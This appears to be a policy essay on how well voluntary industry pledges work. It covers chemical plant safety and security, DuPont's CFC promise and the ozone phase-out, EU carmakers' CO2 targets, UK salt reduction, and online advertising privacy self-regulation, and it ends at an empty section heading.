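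Studies of certification's effects have been discouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. King is more positive. He cites his own 2005 work, which found that members were more likely to have environmental management systems, and says these systems were reducing the toxic waste plants generated. That finding concerns membership rather than the effect of the audits, and it was published in the year the requirement began.

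Under the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification*, outside auditors follow the association's procedures to check whether a company's management system conforms to the specification. A company can pass with an orderly system for setting targets and still emit as much as before. By 2025 nearly 1,200 plants were undergoing these audits. The association also publishes its members' combined emissions, but without a comparison group. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that hazardous air pollutants were up 2% since 2017, while the 2025 edition reported that they were down 6%. Part of the difference may come from changes in the data's scope and collection, which the association's *Protecting the Environment* mentions.

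The distributors who resell these manufacturers' chemicals were stricter with one another. Their association made outside verification compulsory before the manufacturers did and, by Nash's account, terminated the membership of three companies in 1995 and later nine more for refusing it. Under their codes, manufacturers had to check their distributors, and a distributor that failed could lose its suppliers. Distributors therefore had a commercial reason to accept inspections, which manufacturers lacked until carmakers began asking questions.

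### Plant security after September 2001

One of Responsible Care's ten guiding principles committed members to work with government "in creating responsible laws, regulations and standards". The association also lobbied. Phillips called it largely an advocacy organisation and wrote that good safety performance made its advocacy "more effective and compelling".

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people in Washington feared that terrorists would strike a chemical plant near a city. Senator Jon Corzine introduced a bill that autumn to make plants assess their weaknesses and, where practicable, switch to safer chemicals or processes. In June 2002 the association adopted a Responsible Care security code that required members to assess their sites and fix the problems they found. Outsiders such as local emergency officials would confirm that a company had made the physical improvements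 it promised, but would not judge whether its assessment was sound. In July a Senate committee approved Corzine's bill 19 to 0.

The association and other industry groups then lobbied hard against the bill, objecting above all to letting the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decide which processes a plant should use. Several Republicans who had voted for the bill in committee withdrew their support, and the full Senate never voted on it. The security code let opponents argue that the industry was already acting, but it is hard to say how much that mattered. Republicans won control of the Senate that November, and the bill might have died even without the code. The code also could not replace a law, because it bound only the association's members, who in the 1990s had owned about a third of the plants in King and Lenox's sample.

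The association soon supported a federal security programme under the new Department of Homeland Security, as long as officials could not dictate chemicals or processes. In October 2006 Congress created a similar programme in a section of a spending law. High-risk plants had to assess their vulnerability and carry out a security plan that met federal standards, and the department could fine plants that did not comply or order them to stop operating. The department could not reject a plan for lacking a particular measure, so it could not require a plant to use a safer chemical. It could accept a private security programme in place of its own if the private programme met the same requirements.

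The association later supported renewing the rules. This suggests that it did not oppose binding security rules in principle, although members already following the code also stood to gain from a law that bound their rivals. The rules lapsed in July 2023 after one senator objected to a quick vote on renewal.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

The fight over which chemicals companies may sell lasted much longer. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let some 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without new testing. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1989 the agency banned most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not met these requirements. The EPA rarely tried to restrict an existing chemical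 under the Act for the next 25 years.

The association defended the Act for most of that time. In 2009 it said it would support reform, but it opposed the bills that Senator Frank Lautenberg introduced over the next two years, arguing that their safety standard was too strict to be workable. By then it had reason to want some kind of national law, because states were restricting chemicals on their own and large retailers were dropping products that worried their customers. It backed a compromise bill in 2013 and then the law named after Lautenberg that Congress passed in 2016.

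The 2016 law requires the EPA to review chemicals already on the market and to meet deadlines. The agency must judge whether a chemical is too risky without considering what a restriction would cost. It must also make a finding on the safety of each new chemical before a company can sell it, and it can now order tests more easily. In return, the industry got some federal preemption. Once the EPA makes a final decision on a chemical, states generally cannot add new restrictions against the same risks, though the law left many older state rules in place.

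## Ozone: DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs if the evidence came in

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, one of its best-known products, if they turned out to be dangerous. This went further than the later Responsible Care program, which asked chemical companies to run their plants better.

DuPont sold chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, a family of gases and liquids, under the name Freon. They were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts. DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air*, a study of the company's strategy (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

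In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. Almost nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer.

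### The promise of 1975

In a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" should "reputable evidence show that some fluorocarbons cause a health hazard" by depleting ozone. This wording comes from *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace briefing. Maxwell and Briscoe quote another version from the same year, in which officials pledged to stop "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Neither version specified a judge of the evidence, a threshold for ozone loss or a deadline.

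At the time, DuPont was asking Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research. It had some claim to good faith, because in 1972, before anyone had suggested that CFCs harmed ozone, it had invited other producers to study what happened to the gases after release. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) credits the resulting industry panel with at least $20 million of research funding.

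*Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response* (Schulz, 1975) describes a different rule, which a federal task force proposed in 1975 after considering the same evidence. The task force wanted to end the uses that released the two main CFCs unless concrete proof against the theory emerged within two and a half years. It reasoned that the effects were delayed, so by the time anyone could measure the damage, much of it would have happened and more would be on the way. The industry answered that CFCs should be presumed innocent until proven guilty. If the science stayed uncertain, the task force's rule would end most uses of CFCs, while DuPont's promise would let production continue.

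The company's scientists also set a demanding standard of proof. In a 1976 article in Perfumer & Flavorist, one of them asked whether the chemistry in the ozone models was quantitatively accurate and whether "our understanding" was "adequately complete". Both are reasonable scientific questions, but researchers can almost always find a reason to call their understanding incomplete.

Some companies that used CFCs began dropping them before the evidence was settled. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using them in its sprays, and other consumer brands followed. According to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, worldwide CFC use had been growing by about 10% a year but fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, with the whole decline in the United States. Federal agencies banned most aerosol uses in 1978. European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, and according to Maxwell and Briscoe,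 DuPont and other US manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the American action.

### The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy

In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer, the EPA proposed extending controls beyond aerosols and in time banning CFCs altogether. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which included businesses that used CFCs as well as the companies that made them, to resist the plan. Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, explains that small firms in every congressional district could influence lawmakers more than a few chemical giants could. Senator John Chafee remembered "a parade of CFC users coming through" to warn him about their refrigeration businesses.

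Linden partly credits the Alliance with the collapse of congressional support for new limits. Maxwell and Briscoe think the Alliance was hardly needed, because the public had lost interest after the aerosol ban and the Reagan administration disliked regulation anyway. Either way, DuPont was lobbying against controls on a product it had promised to stop making under certain conditions.

The evidence weakened for a while. A 1981 industry paper in the files of the UN environment agency, UNEP, reports that three statistical analyses of ozone measurements from the 1970s, one of them by DuPont, found no decline. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. An impartial observer could reasonably have concluded in 1983 that DuPont's condition had not been met.

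DuPont's treatment of substitutes is harder to defend. It spent $15 million developing them in the late 1970s, then all but stopped soon after Reagan's election. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, explained that substitutes could never compete on price while CFCs remained on sale. Cutting the research made commercial sense, but it also made DuPont's promise harder to keep, because the company would need a replacement if it had to stop making CFCs.

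The company also misjudged, or misrepresented, how fast the market was growing. The lower forecast of ozone loss in 1983 assumed flat production, and DuPont's representatives repeatedly told scientific meetings that the CFC market was "mature". Linden reports that output was growing by roughly 7% a year. DuPont maintained that it did not know this until 1986, when EPA officials confronted the industry with three independent forecasts. But it had helped set up the industry's system for reporting production, so it was well placed to know. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who had believed the company, later accused it of lying.

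### The change of position in 1986

In May 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. Nobody had predicted it, and researchers disagreed about the cause. The following year, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran models that assumed rising CFC production and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario.

On 26 September 1986, DuPont called for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. It still saw "no immediate hazard" at current levels, but it conceded that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. It estimated that companies could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years if the market or regulators gave them a reason to. DuPont had abandoned most of its own research on substitutes about five years earlier.

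By then the company had commercial reasons to want a limit on CFCs. It had made little money from them since the aerosol ban left American producers with too much capacity. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But customers would pay those prices only if governments restricted CFCs.

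DuPont also expected regulation. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Records in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the State Department similarly worried that, without a treaty, the courts would probably force the EPA to impose cuts on American companies alone. DuPont had already lost ground to European rivals once, so it preferred a treaty, but it made its support depend on assurances that the terms would not favour those rivals.

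In September 1987, 24 nations signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFCs by half over roughly a decade and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Reagan had overruled opponents in his cabinet after his economic advisers estimated that the benefits of a freeze and an initial 20% cut would be about 100 times the costs. DuPont supported the treaty but still argued publicly that the science justified a limit on production rather than an immediate reduction.

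### Three weeks in March 1988

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. Heckert replied on 4 March that the company "stands by its 1975 commitment" but that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. He added that no one had measured how much CFCs had contributed to any change in ozone. This described the evidence narrowly, because the previous September a research aircraft in the Antarctic ozone hole had found chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, at about 500 times its normal level as the ozone plummeted. C&EN (1988), a chemistry magazine, published the data.

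On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed advised their division to cut production, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

No law yet required this. The treaty and the rules the EPA had proposed in December required only a 50% cut. The head of the EPA first called for going beyond the treaty in September 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. Governments did not agree on a full phase-out until June 1990.

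However, DuPont now made its promise conditional on substitutes becoming available. At first it gave no timetable, unlike the makers of foam food packaging, who promised a month later to switch by the end of the year (Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*). It then set a target of 2000. In January 1990 the company testified that a deadline of July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to a passage reproduced by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group. In October 1991 scientists reported that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, and DuPont moved its own target to 1996. Four months later President George H. W. Bush set the end of 1995 as the national deadline, so the phase-out was a legal requirement by the time it was due to finish.

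### Did DuPont keep its promise, or wait until it paid?

DuPont says it followed the science. McFarland (2007), in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, told Congress that DuPont had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally", more than two years before the treaty required a phase-out. Another DuPont official testified that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week of the decision.

Maxwell and Briscoe reply that nobody needed to, because management had concluded in 1986 that the future lay in substitutes for CFCs. A manager at ICI, a British competitor, did not see DuPont's 1988 announcement as a major change. Publicity mattered too, and DuPont's head of external affairs urged his colleagues to make the announcement before another producer did and took the credit.

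A more cynical explanation is that DuPont backed regulation because it already had substitutes ready. According to Dialogue Earth, the company identified one leading candidate, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested this idea by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. The counts were low and flat until 1987. Patents then rose by about 400% and articles by about 500% relative to a group of other industrial chemicals, though a second method gave increases of only 135% and 180%.

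Dugoua found that patenting rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, whereas we would have expected a rush of patents if companies had been hiding finished inventions. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but companies still had to test their toxicity, learn to make them cheaply and adapt equipment to use them. The counts cover the whole industry, so they cannot rule out a secret at one company, but they make it unlikely that DuPont was simply waiting to sell a finished product.

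The timing of DuPont's decision is the best evidence that science mattered. DuPont refused to stop making CFCs on 4 March 1988 and agreed to on 24 March. Its commercial reasons for stopping were about as strong on both dates, and the main change between them was the panel's report. This evidence is not conclusive, because DuPont's officials knew the report would also bring stricter rules sooner.

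DuPont never faced strong evidence at a time when stopping would have been expensive. The closest case was in 1980, when the National Academy was forecasting a 16% loss of ozone and DuPont had no affordable substitute for CFCs. DuPont responded by organising against regulation. It deserves credit for keeping its promise in 1988 and for going further than the law then required, but there is little reason to think it would have done so at a heavy financial loss.

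The delay did harm, though nobody can say exactly how much. According to Linden, the world produced nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988, and CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades. Other companies made most of them, and would have replaced some of DuPont's output if DuPont had stopped. The clearest avoidable loss is the period of about five years when DuPont did little work on substitutes.

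### How promises to stop can fail

A promise to stop if a danger appears is easy to make while the danger seems remote. It becomes expensive to keep once the danger appears, and the company that bears the expense often decides whether the condition has been met. DuPont set the condition, helped produce the evidence and judged whether the evidence met it. In 1988 it finally responded to a finding from a panel it did not control. If DuPont had named such a panel in 1975 to judge the evidence, it would have been much harder for the company to keep asking for more proof.

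A numerical threshold would also have helped, but it would have caused other problems. Suppose DuPont had promised to stop when the National Academy predicted an ozone loss above 5%. The 1980 forecast would have triggered the promise, and the 1982 and 1983 forecasts would have released the company from it. DuPont might have closed plants and then had grounds to reopen them two years before the discovery of the ozone hole. A workable condition therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence reverses and who bears the cost of a false alarm.

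Waiting for measured damage is a poor rule for harms that build up slowly and last a long time, though it does avoid false alarms. The task force solved this by setting a date by which the evidence had to favour the product. With such a deadline, continued uncertainty hurts the producer, who then has a reason to pay for research that settles the question. Under DuPont's wording, the company instead gained from every year the question stayed open.

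Competition also makes a promise to stop difficult. If one producer stops while others continue, it loses sales and the danger may hardly shrink. An AI company that promised to pause training would face the same problem. The Montreal Protocol reduced it for CFCs by restricting all the main producers at once. A company serious about its promise should therefore support a rule that would make its competitors stop under the same conditions. DuPont supported such a rule from 1986, after helping to fight one for the previous six years.

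Outsiders can also check whether a company is preparing to stop making a product long before anyone knows if it will have to. DuPont gave a warning sign in about 1981, when it cut back its research on CFC substitutes, seven years before the senators asked it to keep its promise.

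## Cars and salt: two pledges with numerical targets

Unlike DuPont's 1975 promise, the later pledges by European carmakers and British food companies contained numbers that outsiders could check. Supervision of both pledges changed partway through. A law replaced the carmakers' pledge in 2009, while British ministers gave food companies more freedom in 2011.

### 140 grams by 2008

In 1995 the average new car in the European Union emitted 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre. *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, says EU leaders wanted to cut this to 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. CORDIS's *Reduced carbon dioxide emissions from cars* records that in March 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) offered 140 grams by 2008 instead. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, accepted this weaker target. Japanese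 and Korean makers promised the same figure by 2009. The Council of the European Union later described such pledges as one of three pillars of its strategy, alongside consumer information and tax incentives for efficient cars.

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999* (1999) gave the pledge official recognition. The Commission said it would propose a binding law if carmakers missed the target or fell too far behind. From 2000, EU law required national governments to report the emissions of newly registered cars every year, so carmakers were not left to assess their own progress.

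However, the target was an average for the whole association, and no company had a published share of it. A maker of heavy cars could free-ride, in the sense described earlier, by leaving the effort to makers of small ones. The threatened law would also punish every company, including those that had done their part.

The table shows new cars' official average CO2 emissions in grams per kilometre. The left half covers the years of the pledge before the Commission proposed a law.

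| Year | Average | Year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 172 | 2008 | 154 |
| 2001 | 170 | 2009 | 146 |
| 2002 | 167 | 2010 | 140 |
| 2003 | 166 | 2011 | 136 |
| 2004 | 163 | 2012 | 132 |
| 2005 | 162 | 2013 | 127 |
| 2006 | 161 | 2014 | 123 |
| 2007 | 159 | 2015 | 120 |

Carmakers met an interim goal of 165 to 170 grams in 2003, then slowed down. The 2008 average was 153.5 grams, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010), so the industry achieved about 70% of the promised cut. Earlier reports had reduced each figure by 0.7% to allow for a change in the test since the pledge, which would lower the 2008 average only to 152.4 grams. The average also includes Asian makers, who had another year to meet their target, and countries that joined the EU after 1998, but neither can explain a shortfall this large.

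Carmakers blamed both buyers, who wanted bigger and more powerful cars, and safety rules that added weight. Both pressures were real, but the companies had promised a result, and they decided which cars to build and advertise.

### The law that followed

In 2007 the Commission proposed a legal limit of 130 grams by 2012, stricter than the 140 grams the makers had promised but weaker than the 120 grams that EU leaders had wanted by 2010. German companies, which sold many large cars, lobbied hard to weaken it, and Chancellor Angela Merkel backed them. In June 2008 she and President Nicolas Sarkozy of France agreed to stagger the cuts until 2015 and to lower the proposed fine from €95 to €50 per excess gram for each car.

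A research institute asked by Transport & Environment to examine the delay found that phasing in the limit would lead to "significantly reduced levels of compliance", according to the group's *MEPs' call for 'phased' CO2 limits amounts to a postponement*. Carmakers could count their cleanest cars first, which would let many of the most polluting companies put off any cuts for about two more years.

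The makers won much of what they wanted in the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009). In 2012 only the cleanest 65% of a company's new cars had to meet its target on average, and the share did not reach 100% until 2015. Companies that sold heavier cars got looser targets. The regulation kept the fine of €95 per gram, but until 2018 the first three grams over the limit cost only €5, €15 and €25. A company three grams over would pay €45 per car instead of the full €285.

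Even so, the law gave each company its own target and a fine for missing it. In an example from Bocconi University's *Car Sales Suggest CO₂ Emissions Penalty Suspension Hinder Auto Innovation in Europe*, a company that sold 100,000 cars and missed its target by five grams would owe €47.5 million at the full rate.

Average emissions fell by about 1.3% a year from 1995 to 2007 and by about 3.5% a year from 2007 to 2015. The industry reached 130 grams in 2013, two years before the law applied in full.

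The law was not the only cause of this. Oil prices peaked in the summer of 2008 and a recession followed, so people bought smaller cars. France began taxing high-emission cars and subsidising cleaner ones in January 2008. In 2009, when emissions fell by 5%, several governments were paying drivers to scrap old cars, and many of those drivers bought small new ones.

These explanations fit 2008 and 2009 better than the years that followed. Oil prices more than halved between mid-2014 and early 2015, yet average emissions fell by another 3% in 2015. Then, with the limit met and the next one years away, the average rose from 118 grams in 2016 to 122 in 2019. It fell by 12% in 2020, the year a new limit of 95 grams took effect. Subsidies for electric cars helped, and the pandemic disrupted sales. But fuel prices alone can hardly explain a pattern that follows the legal deadlines so closely.

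The carmakers kept lobbying. In 2013 the German government persuaded other countries to reopen an agreement on the 2020 limit, according to Transport & Environment's *German dirty deals kill 2020 cars CO2 agreement*. Dahl (2025) reports in *How carmakers fought EU emission rules and won* that the European Parliament approved softer terms for the tighter 2025 limit in May of that year, after months of pressure from the industry. Binding rules can be weakened too, but the companies had to win votes to do it, whereas in 2008 they could miss their pledge without anyone's permission and pay nothing.

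### Cleaner in the laboratory than on the road

Both the pledge and the law relied on a laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official results with drivers' fuel records. It found that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the test in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015.

Applying those percentages to the official averages puts emissions on the road at roughly 185 grams in 2001, rather than 170, and roughly 170 grams in 2015, rather than 120. By this estimate, emissions fell by only about 8% on the road, compared with 30% in the test.

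Much of the gap was legal. The test rules let engineers use low-resistance tyres and prepare the car in other ways that few drivers would. Some fuel-saving features, such as switching the engine off when the car stops, also helped more in the test than in ordinary driving. (Volkswagen's illegal software, exposed in 2015, concerned nitrogen oxides, a different pollutant.)

The gap between test results and actual fuel use widened fastest after about 2008, once companies faced fines for missing a target. The official figures therefore overstate how much better the law worked than the pledge. A fine gives a company a reason to improve whatever the regulator measures, and the cheapest way to lower a test result may do little to reduce emissions on the road. The EU began replacing the test in 2017 and has since required new cars to record the fuel they actually use.

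### Salt targets and named firms

Eating too much salt raises blood pressure, which causes heart disease and strokes. About three quarters of the salt that British people eat is already in the processed food they buy, so manufacturers can reduce it more easily than customers can.

In July 2003 the public health minister, Melanie Johnson, told Parliament that she had no current plans to legislate if companies failed to cut salt voluntarily (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 July 2003 vol 409 cc234-5W*). The industry's trade body, the Food and Drink Federation, had just promised to cut sodium in some soups and sauces by 10% that year, with further cuts "subject to consumer acceptance".

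Eleven months later Johnson wrote to more than twenty companies, including Heinz, McDonald's and Sainsbury, to say that their plans did not go far enough. Partos (2004) reported in *UK minister stuns food industry over salt accusations* that she gave them until September to produce better ones. She wanted cuts of up to 45% in foods such as bread and sausages. According to a newspaper report cited by Just Food, the government was considering a law requiring health warnings on very salty products. Three trade bodies complained of "inept political spin". That week Heinz said it would cut salt in its baked beans that summer, and by 15% across the rest of its range in 2005.

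The Food Standards Agency (FSA), a government body independent of ministers, ran the programme. In 2006 it published salt targets for 85 kinds of food, which companies agreed to reach by 2010. The agency planned to review progress after two years and lower the targets, typically by another 10% to 20%, so that people's tastes could adjust. It kept a database of salt levels in foods on sale and measured salt in the urine of random samples of adults. A campaign group, Consensus Action on Salt and Health, ran its own surveys of products and publicised the worst.

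No law required any of this, but a food industry employee told Mwatsama (*Public health policy struggles*, 2016) that the pressure was so high "that it's not voluntary". The salt in British bread fell by 20% between 2001 and 2011, and companies reported no loss of sales, according to *Food and the responsibility deal* (MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues, 2015). MacGregor chairs the campaign group that helped design the programme, so he has an interest in its success, but *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* also reports a large cut, with 57% less salt in breakfast cereals in 2011 than in 2004.

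The FSA sped up and spread a change that a few companies had already begun. Heinz was reducing salt in the 1980s, and the supermarket chain Asda announced a plan covering 4,000 products in 1998.

### The Responsibility Deal

After the 2010 election the new health secretary, Andrew Lansley, moved nutrition policy from the FSA to his own department. In 2011 he launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies chose from a menu of pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work, and reported their own progress. He argued in a speech, quoted in *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*, that partnership would achieve "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". By September 2013, 16 of the 21 members of the Deal's main oversight group represented industry, according to *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*.

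The FSA's existing salt targets for 2012 carried over into the Deal. MacGregor and his co-authors say that Lansley wanted to scrap them and kept them only after lobbying, and that he refused to set new ones for 2014. After he left, his department published targets for 2017. Only 39 companies signed up to these, down from 80 for the previous set, though by one estimate the 39 had about 60% of the market.

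Mwatsama found that companies that signed the pledge attracted more criticism than those that did not, because campaigners could hold them to something. The signatories thought this unfair, and it gave companies an unexpected reason not to sign. Campaigners watched the pledge closely but nobody enforced it, which put careful companies at a disadvantage, whereas adverse selection assumes that a pledge protects whoever signs it.

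In 2019, Anthony Laverty and colleagues tried to measure how the change of policy affected people's health. They used national surveys in which adults collected their urine for 24 hours, the most reliable way to measure salt intake. They fitted one straight line to the years before 2011 and another to the years after, a method called interrupted time series. Before the Deal, average daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year for men and 0.12 grams for women. Afterwards, it fell by 0.11 grams a year for men and 0.07 grams for women.

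The team then simulated the English population twice, once with the old trend continuing and once with the slower one. The slower fall produced about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke between 2011 and 2018, and about 1,500 of stomach cancer. If nothing changed, another 26,000 cases of heart disease and stroke and 3,800 of stomach cancer would follow by 2025.

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake* collected outside opinions. Alun Hughes of University College London thought the work good, but pointed out that nobody can verify the assumption that salt would have kept falling at its old pace. Tom Sanders, a nutrition professor at King's College London, found the estimated harm "extraordinarily high" for such a small difference in salt and doubted the link with stomach cancer. He also suggested that progress may have slowed because many people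 dislike unsalted food, in which case it would have slowed under the FSA too. (Sanders had worked as a consultant to food companies.)

### The fight over traffic-light labels

While food companies were reducing salt, many were fighting the FSA over labels. The agency wanted red, amber and green symbols on the front of packets to show whether a food was high, medium or low in fat, sugar and salt. Its research found that shoppers preferred labels with colours and understood them better.

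Many manufacturers objected that this would demonise particular foods. They promoted a rival label that gave each nutrient as a percentage of a guideline daily amount, with no red symbol. The Food and Drink Federation launched a national advertising campaign for it in January 2007, timed to coincide with the FSA's own campaign. Mwatsama reports that more than 50 companies were using the rival label within months, and 95 by the end of 2011.

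EU law prevented Britain from making its traffic-light labels compulsory, so that decision was up to the EU. The industry promoted its own label in Brussels and lobbied against traffic-light labels, and in 2010 the European Parliament voted against making them compulsory. Opponents also attacked Britain's voluntary scheme as a barrier to trade, which led to a formal EU investigation.

The industry was divided, however. Sainsbury's committed to traffic-light labels in 2004, and the last of the big British supermarkets agreed to use them in 2012, days before the government announced a national scheme.

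Companies could cut salt gradually without shoppers noticing, while their competitors did the same, whereas a red symbol on the front of a packet might send a customer to another product that day. It is less clear that the labels would have made people much healthier. *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) summarises reviews which found that front-of-packet labels probably had limited influence on what people chose, though they may encourage manufacturers to change their recipes.

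### What would have happened anyway

Knai and colleagues evaluated the Deal with funding from the Department of Health. They read the plans that companies had submitted for six food pledges, found 312 planned actions, and judged whether the Deal had prompted each one. A plan to raise the vegetable content of meals by 10% by a future date would count as new, but calorie cuts that a company said it had been making for years would not. Two people rated each plan separately, and a third settled disagreements.

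The evaluators judged that the Deal had probably brought about 26% of the actions and possibly another 37%. The remaining 37% had already happened or were under way. Nearly half of those who signed the salt pledge planned to change recipes, but the evaluators attributed none of those changes to the Deal. In separate interviews, many of the 50 people who knew the Deal well said that companies often pledged work they had already begun or planned.

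This method depends on what companies chose to write in their plans. The evaluators took the plans at face value, which probably made the Deal look more effective than it was. But a company given little guidance might have described new work as part of a continuing effort, which would have made the Deal look less effective. Susan Jebb, who chaired the Deal's food network, welcomed the evaluation and remained optimistic about the programme, according to Just Food.

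Companies were already changing their recipes in 2011, largely because of salt targets they had agreed with the FSA two years earlier. They would have done this work without the Deal, but much of it might have depended on the earlier pressure.

The trend in salt intake is less clear than Laverty's two straight lines suggest. Ashford, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *National Diet and Nutrition Survey*, analysed the official surveys from 2005 onwards and found one significant drop, between 2005/06 and 2008/09, and no significant change in the following decade. On that reading, progress stalled while the FSA was still in charge. Public Health England published averages of 8.8 grams a day in 2005/06, 8.5 in 2011 and 8.0 in 2014. By those figures, however, intake fell about three times as fast in the Deal's first three years as in the five or six years before it.

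The analyses disagree partly because they start at different dates. Laverty's team included a survey from 2000/01, when intake was much higher, which made the earlier trend steeper. The surveys are also small. Ashford and colleagues needed 565 complete samples to have a good chance of detecting a fall of half a gram, while the slowdown that Laverty's team attributed to the Deal amounts to about 0.2 grams over three years. Laverty's team found this slowdown statistically significant, but only by assuming that any change of direction came in 2011.

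The estimate of extra disease depends on how salt intake would have changed without the Deal. If intake had kept falling in a straight line, the Deal caused 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke by 2018. Laverty's team also tested a fall that gradually levelled off, which reduces the estimate to 6,100. If intake had already stopped falling in 2008/09, the Deal may have caused no extra cases.

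Salt intake probably did rise later. Queen Mary University of London's *Increased salt intake in England from 2014-18* reports an increase from 7.58 grams a day in 2014 to 8.39 in 2018, although Ashford and colleagues did not find the change over those years statistically significant. The better evidence against the Deal is that the evaluators found no recipe changes it had prompted, and that half the signatories left.

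The carmakers' pledge raises the same difficulty, because some of the improvement would have happened without it. Diesels emit less CO2 per kilometre than similar petrol cars, and most governments taxed diesel fuel less than petrol. Diesel's share of new cars in western Europe rose from less than a quarter in 1995 to more than half by 2007. The companies missed their target even with this shift to diesel.

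Neither case has a good comparison group. The EU law covered every large carmaker at once. Scotland kept nutrition policy with the FSA, but the same companies sell much the same food on both sides of the border. The evidence is better for cars because the official average changed pace several times, mostly in line with the legal deadlines. The Responsibility Deal provides only one policy change to study, and it came when salt intake may already have stopped falling.

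## Online advertising: privacy promises as the threat of law rose and fell

Unlike the Responsibility Deal, online advertising in the United States provides several policy changes to study. The chance of a federal privacy law rose around 2000, fell in 2001 and rose again from about 2007. If pledges depend on the threat of regulation, the industry's privacy promises should have strengthened and weakened at about the same times.

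### The Network Advertising Initiative

When someone opens a web page, an outside company called an advertising network often supplies the adverts. Its server can place a cookie, a small text file containing an identification number, in the person's browser. If the person later opens an unrelated site that uses the same network, the browser sends the number back and the network can link the two visits. Over time the network builds a profile of the person's interests and uses it to choose adverts. Most people never noticed these networks. The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) explained that many profiles carried no name, but that networks sometimes linked them to named people and could add offline purchases and survey answers.

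In November 1999, at an FTC workshop on the practice, DoubleClick and other leading networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI). They worked out its rules with government staff. According to *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007), privacy groups had no part in the talks until seven senators intervened, and then saw a draft only eight days before publication. Dixon runs the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, so her account is a critic's, but she took her membership figures from archived copies of the NAI's website.

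Members promised to make websites tell visitors about the tracking and to let people opt out of it. They also promised not to attach a name to data they had collected anonymously unless the person agreed. Either an outside body would check that they complied, or they would publish independent audits.

The FTC called the NAI's rules "a solid self-regulatory scheme" in July 2000 but still asked Congress for a law. The NAI's members had over 90% of the market by revenue, but only a law could bind other companies, newcomers and members who quit. The FTC thought following the NAI's rules would probably count as compliance with such a law, so members who meant to keep their promises had little to fear from it. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, partly because he feared calling for a law would discourage companies from regulating themselves.

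Other parts of the industry were campaigning for self-regulation. At a Senate hearing in 2000, the Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of companies and trade associations, presented its own efforts as an alternative to legislation (FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*). In 2001, while Congress was debating privacy bills, executives from companies such as IBM and Ford announced a $30 million to $40 million campaign to show people how to protect their own privacy online.

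### After the threat faded

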